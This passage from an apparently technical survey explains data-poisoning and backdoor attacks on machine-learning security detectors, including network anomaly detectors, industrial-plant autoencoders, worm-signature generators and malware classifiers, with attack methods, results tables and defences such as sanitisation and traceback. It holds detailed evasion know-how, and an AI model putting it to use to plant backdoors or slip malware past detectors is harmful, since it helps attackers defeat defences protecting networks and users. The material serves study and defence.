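Some detectors learn how measurements normally vary together. Lakhina and colleagues proposed one in 2004 for backbone networks, which carry traffic between regional hubs. It detects unusual traffic volumes, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker floods a target with traffic. The operator measures the total traffic on every link. Because a flow between two hubs crosses several links, the totals tend to rise and fall together.

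Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which such data vary most. This detector treats the top four directions as normal. It subtracts the part of each new measurement that lies along them and raises an alarm if the remainder, called the residual, is too large.

The attacker poisons this model by adding traffic of fluctuating volume, known as chaff, to the flow they intend to flood later. The extra variation turns PCA's normal directions towards that flow. Suppose, for example, that a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 9 on the first and 1 on the second, and that the detector keeps one normal direction. That direction runs along the first link. A flood that adds equal volume to both links lies at 45 degrees to that direction and leaves a residual of 71% of the flood's size.

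Now the attacker sends chaff with a variance of 4 over both links at once. The links' variances rise to 13 and 5, and the links vary together, with a covariance of 4. The normal direction turns by 22.5 degrees, halfway towards the direction of the flood, so the same flood leaves a residual of only 38%.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The data covered 54 links, including the hubs' own entry and exit points, at five-minute intervals. The attacker controlled one hub, added chaff during the training week and launched a denial-of-service attack the following week. One kind of chaff switched at random between nothing and a fixed amount. A more effective kind added more traffic whenever the link was busier than average.

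| Poisoning | Attacks missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 96% |
| One week, 4% extra traffic | 8% | 92% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic | 24% | 76% |
| Three weeks, traffic up 5% each week | 50% | 50% |

The percentages of extra traffic are averages for the links along the poisoned flow. The slow attack did the most damage, but the comparison isn't quite fair. If the weekly increases compound, traffic ends up about 16% above its original level, which is more chaff than in either one-week attack. Going slowly helps the attacker because traffic never rises by more than 5% from one week to the next.

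Rubinstein and colleagues found that raising the number of normal directions did not protect the detector. In ANTIDOTE (2009), they replaced PCA with a more robust way of estimating those directions. PCA uses squared deviations, so a few very large measurements can dominate the result. The robust method limits the weight of such measurements. The researchers found that the robust detector was resilient to poisoning and had a significantly lower false positive rate than the PCA detector under attack. A robust method has little to discount if the chaff stays within the usual range of traffic, so it probably helps least against the slowest attacks.

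### Autoencoders in industrial plants

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs similar data well and unfamiliar data badly. A detector can therefore use the reconstruction error to measure how far an input is from normal.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reported that an autoencoder monitoring a water treatment plant withstood poisoning for all ten of the relevant attacks in their dataset. They suggested that detectors of physical processes might be more robust than malware or image classifiers. But later that year, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) successfully poisoned autoencoders on the same dataset.

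The dataset comes from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. It records 51 sensor readings and equipment states every second over seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. In a typical attack, the intruder makes a sensor report a low water level so the plant keeps filling a tank until it overflows. The intruder in the study controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false reading, so the intruder cannot show the detector a harmless value while deceiving the controller.

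The intruder has to poison the detector gradually because operators retrain it only on data that raised no alarm. The detector compares each reading with its reconstruction and raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold throughout a short time window. Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the poison. Interpolation takes the largest step towards the planned attack that it can without raising an alarm, retrains the detector, and repeats. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the training process to estimate how a change in the poison would alter the trained model. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the retrained detector missed the planned attack and raised no false alarms on normal data.

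The researchers selected seven attacks and varied the length of the sequences that the autoencoder modelled:

| Sequence length (time steps) | Interpolation: attacks hidden | Poisoned samples needed | Back-gradient: attacks hidden | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

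Each poisoned sample is a long recording that imitates the sensor's normal cycle, so even these small counts add a lot of data. In a companion experiment on artificial signals, the original training set was as long as ten poisoned samples. One of the larger attacks needed 26, so the poison made up 72% of the combined data. Kravchik and colleagues took the need for so much poison as a sign of some inherent robustness. They tested one planned attack at a time, so the results show whether an intruder can hide a chosen attack, but not how far the detection rate falls for attacks in general.

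Attacks that resembled normal operation were easier to hide. Two of the seven attacks changed the sensor reading gradually, and they needed only one or two poisoned samples at the default threshold of 0.2. The researchers had to halve the threshold to make the test informative. In the artificial signals, false readings within the normal range could also differ much more from the true value than false readings outside that range.

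Lowering the threshold was an effective defence, and on this dataset the threshold could drop to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder in most tests but slightly reduced accuracy. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.846 for single time steps to 0.824 for sequences of 40.

Running two detectors side by side also looked promising. In one attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against a detector that used sequences of 2 time steps, and 5 against one that used sequences of 22. When either detector could raise the alarm, the attacker needed 62. The poison must avoid setting off both detectors at every step, which limits how much the attacker can change each time.

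### Network intrusion and federated training

Autoencoders are also used to detect intrusions into computer networks. In Madani and Vlajic (2018), *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, the attacker gradually mixes existing malicious samples into the training set under the label "normal". The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no specially designed samples. This method would work poorly against a detector that screens its own training data, since existing malicious samples are the ones it is most likely to flag.

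Federated training, in which several organisations train a shared detector without pooling their data, weakens that screening. Each site trains on its own traffic and sends its model to a server, which averages the models. If 20 sites train a centroid detector this way, one dishonest site can report a centre 20 radii from the true one and move the average by a full radius in a single round. The server never receives the samples, so it cannot check whether they lay inside the ball.

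The server can, however, reject any reported centre that lies more than one radius from the current average. If the 19 honest sites keep reporting the original centre, the dishonest one can then move the average by no more than 1/19 of a radius, or about 0.053, which is the earlier limit of v / (1 − v) with v at 5%. But honest sites see different traffic and report different centres, so a strict cut-off would also exclude those with unusual traffic. The check is harder still for neural networks, because the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor guide to which inputs the models will accept.

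### Poisoning a detector of drift

Drift is gradual change in the data a detector processes. Some operators run a separate drift detector to decide which new samples need attention. It learns what the training data looked like and picks out samples that no longer fit. Because it learns from data, an attacker can try to poison it too.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a drift detector and a malware classifier together. Human analysts inspect the 500 most drifted samples from a month of new files, about 8% of the files in one dataset and 12% in the other. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it benign and it is not among those 500. The attacker plants a clean-label backdoor by submitting harmless programs that contain the trigger.

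More poison sometimes made the combined attack less successful. CADE, one of the drift detectors, uses an autoencoder that places similar samples close together but must also keep enough detail to reconstruct each one. As the number of poisoned programs grew, the space near the centre of the benign class became too crowded to preserve that detail. The autoencoder then placed samples with the trigger further out, where CADE flagged them as drift and sent them to the analysts. Yang and colleagues observed a similar effect with a second drift detector, Transcendent, when it used the same kind of autoencoder.

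This is a side effect of one design, and an attacker who knows about it can use less poison. The experiment also added all the poison in a single round of retraining, so it did not test an attacker who shifts the drift detector's own baseline a little each month.

### When slow poisoning looks like ordinary drift

An operator could avoid slow poisoning by never retraining the detector, but it would soon go out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two recordings from the same water treatment testbed. The testbed's behaviour had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one.

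The usual compromise is to keep retraining and watch how fast the model changes. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide to anomaly detection software, suggests alerting when key features shift by more than, say, 20%, or when drift is faster than in the past. The three-week attack on the Abilene data might have triggered neither alert. Its total increase of about 16% is below the first limit, and 5% a week would not look fast on a network whose traffic sometimes grows at that rate.

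Poisoning sometimes leaves traces in the data. The most efficient poisoned samples against a centroid detector all lie on the same side, at the edge of the region the detector accepts as normal, whereas ordinary samples are scattered. An attacker can hide this pattern by scattering the poisoned samples too, but each one then moves the centre less, so the attack takes longer.

Poisoning can also lose its effect over time. If the training set has a fixed size n, new legitimate samples keep moving the detector's centre back towards its original position. Once the attacker stops, half of the displacement disappears after about 0.7n further samples, provided the detector still accepts legitimate traffic. Kravchik and colleagues expected normal changes in an industrial plant to make the poison from a very long attack ineffective.

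If poisoned samples look like ordinary ones and shift the model in the same direction and at the same pace as past legitimate changes, no test on the accepted samples alone can distinguish poisoning from legitimate change. The operator needs other evidence. A rise in traffic is less suspicious if a new service went live that week, and more suspicious if it all comes from one hub. A tank's reported water level can be compared with a manual reading. A second sensor is less reliable evidence. Kravchik and colleagues point out that sensors in the same place usually have the same protection and supplier, so an intruder who can corrupt one can probably corrupt both.

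## Poisoning malware classifiers

Malware classifiers learn from labelled files, so an attacker has to account for the label as well as the content. Poisoning can work even when every label is correct, as researchers found in 2006 when they attacked automatic worm-signature generators, a forerunner of today's classifiers.

### Misleading worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. Firewalls block worms with signatures, which are patterns of bytes in the worm's traffic. Analysts wrote most signatures by hand, which took too long when a worm spread quickly. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a system that generated signatures automatically, even for polymorphic worms, which change most of their bytes with every infection attempt. A few bytes have to stay the same for the exploit to work, and Polygraph looked for them by comparing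 a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of harmless traffic.

Polygraph could build three types of signature. A conjunction signature matches traffic that contains every string on a list, and a token-subsequence signature also requires the strings to appear in order. A Bayes signature gives each string a score and matches traffic whose total exceeds a threshold. Polygraph's designers reported that the system still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was noise.

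Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006) that 50% noise was often enough to mislead Polygraph if the attacker designed the noise. With every infection attempt, the worm also sends a decoy that contains no exploit, and a honeynet treats both as suspicious. Each decoy shares some random strings with the copy of the worm that sent it, and these strings are rarer in normal traffic than the exploit's fixed bytes. Polygraph groups similar samples, so it tends to pair each copy with its own decoy and build a signature from strings that no other copy contains.

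To corrupt Bayes signatures, the attacker also gives the decoys overlapping fragments of phrases from ordinary web requests, such as "shockwave-flash", which appeared in about 12% of requests. Polygraph scores each fragment separately. In one of the resulting signatures, the exploit's fixed bytes scored 8.5, while the fragments of "shockwave-flash" scored more than 15 in total, so a harmless request containing that phrase scored higher than the worm.

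With one decoy for each copy of the worm, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of harmless requests, and any higher threshold missed every copy. Perdisci and colleagues obtained these results on their own reimplementation of Polygraph because its software was not public. Spoiling all three signature types at once was harder. One decoy per copy did so in 44% of runs with one pair of phrases and 20% with another. Two decoys per copy did so in 62% and 85% of runs, respectively.

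A defender could keep the decoys out by running the targeted software under close monitoring and accepting only traffic that really exploits it. But *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, also 2006) described attacks that get past this check because every poisoned sample is a real worm with a correct label. Each copy carries extra strings that do nothing, which the paper calls red herrings. A conjunction signature includes them because they occur in every sample. A worm with 400 red herrings can then drop them one at a time, and after each drop the signature misses the worm until the system collects a new sample and issues an update.

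In a simpler version, each copy includes each red herring with probability p. If there are α red herrings, about α × p^s of them will have appeared in all of the first s samples, and the signature will require all of these. The next copy contains every one of them with probability p^(α × p^s), so

false negative rate = 1 − p^(α × p^s)

With 400 red herrings, each included in a worm sample with probability p = 0.995, the signature misses 85% of worms when generated from 10 samples, 52% from 200 and 15% from 500. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with a real exploit that had 800 bytes of unused padding, enough for 400 two-byte strings.

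They also modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while the defender monitored 1,000 addresses. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 computers before the system had the five samples it needed. A worm that dropped its red herrings one by one infected 330,000, and one that included them at random infected 305,000. They assumed that every new signature reached all computers instantly, which favoured the defender.

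Red herrings did not work against Bayes signatures, because Polygraph set the signatures' threshold using harmless traffic, which did not contain the red herrings. Newsome and colleagues overcame this by choosing strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, such as 5%. Each copy of the worm contains only some of these strings, so a legitimate request that contains them all can score higher than the worm. The operator then has to block those requests or let the worm through.

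### How antivirus verdicts become labels

A company that trains a malware classifier may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files, far more than its analysts can inspect. Companies therefore rely on shared platforms such as VirusTotal, which run each file through a pool of antivirus engines and record their verdicts (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*).

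People who build training sets turn these verdicts into labels by choosing a threshold. EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, labels a file malicious only if at least 40 engines on VirusTotal flagged it. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labeled a file malicious if at least four engines flagged it and benign if none did, and they discarded the files in between.

Other companies run the engines that produce the verdicts, so the easiest way for an attacker to get a benign label is to submit a program that really is benign. Severi and colleagues added their trigger to harmless programs and scanned them with two commercial antivirus products, and neither changed its verdict on any of them.

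An attacker who wants a false label has to deceive the antivirus engines. In 2015, Reuters reported that former employees of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of using fake malware samples to make rival products flag harmless files. Kaspersky denied the allegation. Such a scheme would be most effective if antivirus companies copied one another's verdicts, because one mistake could then spread to enough engines to cross the threshold for a malicious label.

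### Backdoors in harmless files

Severi and colleagues used such files to plant a clean-label backdoor. Its trigger is a particular combination of feature values, which the attacker gives first to harmless programs and later to new malware.

The researchers chose the trigger using SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. SHAP assigns each feature of a file a number that estimates how far that feature pushed the classifier towards "malicious" or "benign". Adding up these numbers over many files shows which features influence the classifier most. The attacker can compute the numbers on a substitute model trained on similar files.

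One strategy selects the most influential features independently and gives each a value that is rare or that the classifier treats as weak evidence. The attack is powerful because few clean files contradict what the classifier learns about these values from the poisoned files, but the combination of values looks unusual. The other strategy, which the paper calls "combined", starts with the feature and value that point most strongly to benign software, then discards all files without that value and repeats the search among the rest. The trigger is a combination that real harmless programs already have, so the poisoned files blend in with them.

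The table gives results for four classifiers. LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network, were trained on 600,000 Windows files from EMBER. The random forest, also an ensemble of decision trees, classified PDFs, and the linear support vector machine (SVM) classified Android apps.

| Classifier | Poison fraction | Features in trigger | Detection rate before attack | Detection rate on malware with trigger |
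|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, any feature editable | 1% | 8 | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| EmberNN, any feature editable | 1% | 32 | 98.9% | 5.1% |
| LightGBM, realistic edits only | 1% | 17 | 98.3% | 55.8% |
| Random forest, PDFs | 1.5% | 30 | 99.8% | 21.1% |
| Linear SVM, Android apps | 2% | 30 | 92.4% | 42.9% |

The last column covers only malware that the clean classifier had detected, so without the attack it would be 100% in every row.

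The first two rows overstate the danger because an attacker cannot freely change a real program's features. Most of EMBER's 2,351 features are hashed counts that an attacker cannot set directly. Severi and colleagues found only 17 that their tool could change independently in a working program, including the file size, the timestamp and the number of web addresses in the file. When the trigger used only those 17 features, the classifier still caught more than half of the malware that carried it. Doubling the poison fraction to 2% made the attack nearly as strong as the unrestricted one.

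The edits also failed on many files. The researchers tried to add the LightGBM trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software. They succeeded with 75 harmless programs, all of which still looked benign. Before the edits, 93 of the malicious programs behaved maliciously, but only 47 carried the trigger and still did so afterward. Most of the failures were programs already larger than the file size the trigger required. An attacker who writes new malware could avoid that problem by designing it to fit the trigger.

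Attackers who know less about the classifier do less damage. In one test, the attacker could edit only the 17 features, had only a fifth of the training data, computed the trigger on a different type of model and used the stealthier combined strategy. Detection of malware with the trigger fell by about 11 percentage points when 1% of the training data was poisoned and by about 40 points at 4%.

Poisoning 1% of a training set also takes a lot of files. It took 6,000 in the EMBER experiments and would take a million in a training set of 100 million files. Severi and colleagues did not test whether a smaller fraction would be enough in a larger training set.

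### Why the overall detection rate hides a backdoor

The backdoored classifiers performed as well as clean ones on ordinary files. For LightGBM with the 8-feature trigger, accuracy was 98.6% and the false positive rate was 1.16%, compared with 1.12% before the attack. Because half the test files were malicious, these figures imply a detection rate of about 98.4%, no worse than before.

An overall detection rate is an average over all the malware in the test set. If q is the share of that malware that carries the trigger, d is the detection rate on malware without the trigger, and t is the rate on malware with it, then

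overall detection rate = (1 − q) × d + q × t

With d at 98.4% and t at 2.8%, the backdoor has the following effect:

| Share of test malware with the trigger | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 88.8% |

A test set collected before the attack contains no malware with the trigger, so the classifier's detection rate on it stays at 98.4% however well the backdoor works. Adding recent malware to the test set helps only if it includes some of the attacker's files with correct labels. The classifier now misses those files, so another detector or a human analyst has to find some of them first.

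For the same reason, a high overall detection rate after a repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. The operator needs to measure the detection rate on malware that carries the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger or having samples of the attacker's malware.

### Filtering the training files

Since ordinary tests miss the backdoor, a defender can look for the poisoned files instead. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on the benign-labelled training files, using only the 32 most important features. The most successful was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags samples as unusual if they are isolated after few splits. The table shows its results against triggers made from the 17 realistic features, with 6,000 poisoned files in each training set.

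| Classifier and strategy | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Detection of malware with trigger, before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, independent | 6,000 | 11,480 | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| EmberNN, independent | 6,000 | 14,512 | 41.0% | 99.99% |
| LightGBM, combined | 204 | 8,927 | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| EmberNN, combined | 175 | 13,289 | 84.6% | 80.3% |

Removing all the poison restored almost all of the lost detection, even though the filter also discarded thousands of harmless files. But the filter depended on the defender correctly guessing that the attacker had used important features. When it was applied to all of EMBER's features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

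The combined strategy evaded the filter but was the weaker attack. With realistic edits, only about one in six of the attacker's files got through.

Removing only some of the poisoned files had unpredictable results. Against one independent trigger in EmberNN, a clustering filter removed about half of the poisoned files, but detection fell from 41.0% to 35.1%. The filter also removed nearly half of the harmless files, so poisoned files still made up about 1.8% of those labelled benign, compared with 2% before. Another filter, spectral signatures, removes the samples that stand out most along the main direction of variation in the data. It found only 904 of the 6,000 files poisoned with the combined strategy in EmberNN's training set, but detection rose from 84.6% to 96.9%. On LightGBM, it found 328 poisoned files, and detection fell from 83.2% to 79.3%.

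### A backdoor for one malware family

A defender can also inspect the finished model with MNTD, which trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two halves apart. Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on the stealthiest version of the attack by Severi and colleagues, with a poison fraction of 4%. It achieved an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is the probability that MNTD rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

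Yang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor that works for any malware is easy to find, and that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's files but their own. Their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, uses a trigger meant to work only in combination with features shared by the author's malware family. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the trigger and retrains a local model, aiming to make the chosen family look benign while other malware with the same trigger still looks malicious and harmless apps still look harmless.

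The experiments used 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malware apps from 400 families. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer. The poison fraction was only 0.1%, or about 100 harmless apps with the trigger added. The table gives detection rates for three of the ten families the researchers tried to protect, first when they changed the features directly and then when they inserted real code into the apps. As before, the figures cover only malware that the clean classifier had detected.

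| Protected family | Direct changes: that family with trigger | Direct changes: other malware with trigger | Real code: that family with trigger | Real code: other malware with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 2.1% | 76.6% | 7.5% | 86.7% |
| Leadbolt | 7.3% | 91.3% | 20.9% | 95.9% |
| Tencentprotect | 4.6% | 50.0% | 8.0% | 58.2% |

Yang and colleagues reported the F1 score instead of the detection rate on files without the trigger. It was 0.926 for the clean classifier and between 0.923 and 0.928 for the backdoored ones. Such a score could reveal little about a family as small as Mobisec, which had 48 samples, or 0.3% of the malware in the dataset. Even if all of them carried the trigger and evaded detection, the overall detection rate would fall by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

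The trigger did not always single out the chosen family, because some families had too much in common with other malware. When the researchers protected a family called Cussul, the classifier also missed 66% of other malware carrying the trigger. This matters to the attacker only if it makes the backdoor easier to find, because other malware authors do not add the trigger to their files.

Even then, MNTD did not detect the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor. On the same Android data, it detected a conventional backdoor with an AUC of 0.960, but scored no more than 0.557 on Jigsaw Puzzle for the three families in the table. Inserting real code did not make the backdoor easier for MNTD to detect, and MNTD also failed on Cussul. STRIP, which mixes a suspicious file's features with those of other files and checks whether the verdict stays unusually stable, fell from 0.801 to below 0.5. Activation Clustering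 and Neural Cleanse were also ineffective.

Yang and colleagues suggested searching for a separate backdoor in each malware family, but noted that an attacker could split a family into smaller groups and give each its own trigger. They also suggested removing features specific to one family. That would make the families harder to tell apart and a selective trigger harder to build, though the classifier would have to remain accurate without those features.

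### Newer files and repeated retraining

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it still works on malware released after the classifier was trained. Jigsaw Puzzle does not show whether its backdoor would, because Yang and colleagues randomly split their apps, which date from 2015 and 2016, into training and test sets, so both sets cover the same period. They chose this split to measure the backdoor without the effect of changes in software over time.

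One of their experiments is relevant to retraining. Operators often have older samples of a malware family, correctly labelled as malicious, which might teach the classifier to recognise the family despite the trigger. The researchers added about two thirds of the protected family's samples, without the trigger, to the training set. For each of the three families tested, the classifier still missed at least 88% of the family's malware with the trigger. But these samples also came from the same period, and later variants might lack the shared features that the trigger relies on.

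In their 2026 experiments, Yang, Lie and Papernot tested backdoors on a month of new files. This is closer to everyday operation, although the malware also had to get past a drift detector.

Retraining may not remove the poison either. The poisoned files are harmless programs with correct labels, so relabelling the archive with up-to-date antivirus verdicts would not remove them. As long as the operator keeps them, each new model can learn the backdoor again, although the poisoned fraction will shrink as the archive gains clean files.

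## Finding the poisoned samples

An operator needs a list of the poisoned samples before removing them. The unlearning method that Cao and Yang published in 2015 removes the samples the operator specifies but does not find them, and most training sets are too large to inspect by hand.

A search can miss poisoned samples or flag clean ones by mistake. Its precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned.

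Operators can search for poisoned samples before training, using only the data. They can also wait until someone notices a mistake by the detector, then look for the training samples that caused it.

### Testing each email before training

RONI (reject on negative impact), the test that Nelson and colleagues proposed against dictionary attacks, measures how much damage each email does to a small filter. It draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the training pool. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email under test, then compares their mistakes on the 50. After five trials with fresh samples, it rejects the email if the average damage is too great.

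Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham emails by at least 6.8 on average, more than a quarter of the ham in the validation set. The most harmful ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. Any cut-off between those values catches all the attack emails without flagging any of the ordinary spam.

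The damage is visible because the training set is tiny. One extra email is almost 5% of the 21 that the second filter learns from, whereas its effect would be hard to see among 10,000. However, ordinary spam also looks harmful at this scale, so the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is fairly narrow. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and a dictionary email with far fewer words might well fall below the cut-off.

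RONI misses focused attacks because each one harms a single future message, which is not among the validation emails. It should also miss backdoors, because the validation emails do not contain the trigger.

The pool may also contain poison. If 1% of it is poisoned, a random draw of 20 training emails has an 18% chance of including at least one attack email. The filter trained on that draw is already damaged, so a second attack email may appear to do little further harm. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) therefore classes RONI among the defences that rely on trusted data. Collecting such data can be expensive, and an operator who has enough of it can train on it alone.

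### Comparing models from different periods

Cretu and colleagues, who introduced the term "data sanitization" to machine learning in 2008, used each sample's arrival time to find poisoned data. They assumed that over a long enough training period, any attack would appear in only a few short stretches. The operator divides the period into slices, trains a small anomaly detector on each and has the detectors vote on every sample. If a worm was active during only one of 20 slices, up to 19 detectors will flag its traffic as abnormal.

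This method needs no labels and no trusted data, but it depends on the attack being brief. A boiling frog attack that lasts for the whole training period puts poison into most of the slices, so most of the models learn to accept it. The earliest models might flag the poison, but they would also flag legitimate changes that happened after their slices were collected.

### Poison that passes the filters

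Many sanitisation filters look for outliers, on the reasoning that poison closely resembling clean data would hardly change the model. Koh and colleagues tested whether attackers who plan for such filters can get past them. They used five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. One filter uses the loss, which measures how badly a model fits a sample.

| Filter | What it discards | Why the poison passes |
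|---|---|---|
| L2 | Samples far from the centre of their class | The attacker keeps them within the allowed distance |
| Slab | Samples far from the centre of their class, measured only along the line between the two class centres | The attacker keeps them within the allowed distance |
| Loss | Samples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data | The poisoned model fits them well |
| SVD | Samples that do not follow the data's main directions of variation | Many similar poisoned samples can change those directions |
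| k-NN | Samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Their nearest neighbours are other poisoned samples |

The last two rows show a general weakness of outlier filters. These filters work well on independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned samples to make each other look normal.

Placing the samples close together need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can use copies of just two poisoned samples, one from each class, to produce any model that a varied set could produce. The result covers SVMs and logistic regression, two common types of linear classifier. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region, meaning any point between two accepted points is also accepted. Deleting exact duplicates would not stop such an attack, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

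The researchers developed three attacks that choose poisoned samples differently. The influence attack adjusts the samples step by step, each time estimating how a small change would affect the trained model's errors. The KKT attack starts from a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to end up with, then calculates samples that lead training towards it. The min-max attack repeatedly adds a sample that the current model fits badly but the intended bad model would fit well.

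They tested the attacks on an SVM spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron emails. On 1,035 test emails, its error rate without poison was 2.9%. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails. The table gives the error rate with whichever of the five filters limited the damage most:

| Attack | Error rate after filtering | Time to find poison that raises the error rate to 17% |
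|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

At an error rate of 23.7%, the spam filter misclassified about 245 test emails instead of 30. Each sanitisation filter discarded about 213 training emails, enough to remove all the poison if they had been the right ones. Koh and colleagues reported only the overall error rate, so it is unclear how much of the damage was missed spam and how much was blocked legitimate email.

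The attacker in the experiment knew the clean training data, the test emails and the defender's training method, and could choose the poisoned emails' labels as well as their content. Few outsiders who can only send mail to a spam trap would have that knowledge and control. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that did not have to form readable sentences, so a person might have spotted them immediately.

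Some of the filters also did better when the attacker knew less. The loss filter prevented much of the damage if the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or trained with a single pass over the data. It also limited the error rate under an older version of the min-max attack to 10.0%. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past all five filters, so sanitisation is still useful against attackers who have not planned for it.

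An attack's effect also depends on the kind of data. The influence attack barely affected a classifier of handwritten digits, even with the same proportion of poison. Koh and colleagues suspected that text is easier to attack because it has many more features (5,116 in the Enron data) and its classes are harder to separate.

### Estimating the influence of each sample

An operator can use a known mistake to search for poisoned samples. If a filter has blocked a legitimate email, the operator can ask how removing each training sample would change the verdict on that email. Retraining the filter without each sample in turn would show this, but would take far too long.

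Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to this problem in 2017, estimate the answer from the existing model:

change in loss on the mistake ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ h

Here n is the number of training samples. The gradient g describes how the loss on the misclassified input changes with each model parameter, and h is the same gradient for the training sample being examined. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how the parameters affect one another. If the result is strongly negative, removing the sample should help correct the mistake, so the operator inspects the samples with the most negative results first.

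Poisoned samples usually work as a group, so each one has little influence. In the SpamBayes example, 101 attack emails raised a word's score from 0.048 to 0.510. Removing one of them would lower the score only to 0.507, and removing an ordinary spam email that contains the word would have the same effect.

Influence functions are also slow and unreliable on large neural networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used them to search for backdoor poison in an image classifier's training data. Both the precision and the share of poison found were below 69%. On a larger image dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

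### Tracing a single misclassified input

Shan and colleagues therefore searched for groups of samples. Their traceback method needs the model, its training data, one input that the attacker got past the model, and the wrong label the model gave that input. It starts by treating every training sample as possibly poisoned, then removes benign groups until only the poisoned samples remain.

To form the groups, the method estimates how the model's final layer would differ if the model had learned nothing from a given sample. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the suspected samples into two groups, putting samples with similar effects on the model together even if they do not look alike.

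The method next checks whether the attack depends on either group. It briefly continues training the model so that it becomes maximally uncertain about the samples in one group while still classifying the rest correctly. This imitates removal without the cost of retraining. The group is innocent if

loss after removal ≤ loss before removal

where both losses measure how well the model's output matches the attacker's wrong label. Suppose a backdoored classifier is 95% confident that a malicious file is benign, which corresponds to a loss of 0.05. If removing a group raises that confidence to 97%, the loss falls to 0.03 and the group is innocent. If the confidence drops to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30 and the group remains under suspicion. Removing clean data tends not to weaken the attack, because poison then makes up a larger share of what is left.

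The method discards the innocent group, divides the remaining samples again, and repeats these steps until it can discard nothing more. This took at most four rounds in four of the image experiments.

Shan and colleagues also tested their traceback method on a clean-label backdoor in EmberNN, the neural malware classifier that Severi and colleagues had attacked. The method found 98.2% of the poisoned files with 99.2% precision in about 58 minutes. At those rates, a search for 6,000 poisoned files would miss 108 and wrongly flag about 48 clean ones. Severi and colleagues' best filter had removed thousands of clean files along with the poisoned ones.

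The poisoned samples that the traceback misses may also matter less than the others. In a face recognition experiment, Shan and colleagues repeated the attack without the missed samples, and the attack's success rate fell by only 0.08%. Leaving out the same number of poisoned samples at random lowered it by 1.02%.

The researchers tested several ways an attacker could evade the traceback, and the most effective lowered its precision and the share of poison found by less than 4%. For comparison, they adapted four existing defences to search for poison after an attack. Some worked against simple attacks, but all failed against stronger ones.

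These results depend on the operator having an input that exploited the poison. The operator has no such input if nobody has noticed the backdoor, and starting from a file that got through by ordinary evasion would mean searching for poison that does not exist. The method also assumes that the attacker poisoned no more than half of the training data. It searches only for the samples behind the mistake it is given, so if several attackers poisoned the same detector independently, the operator needs an example of each attack.

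### How KARMA searches for the cause of errors

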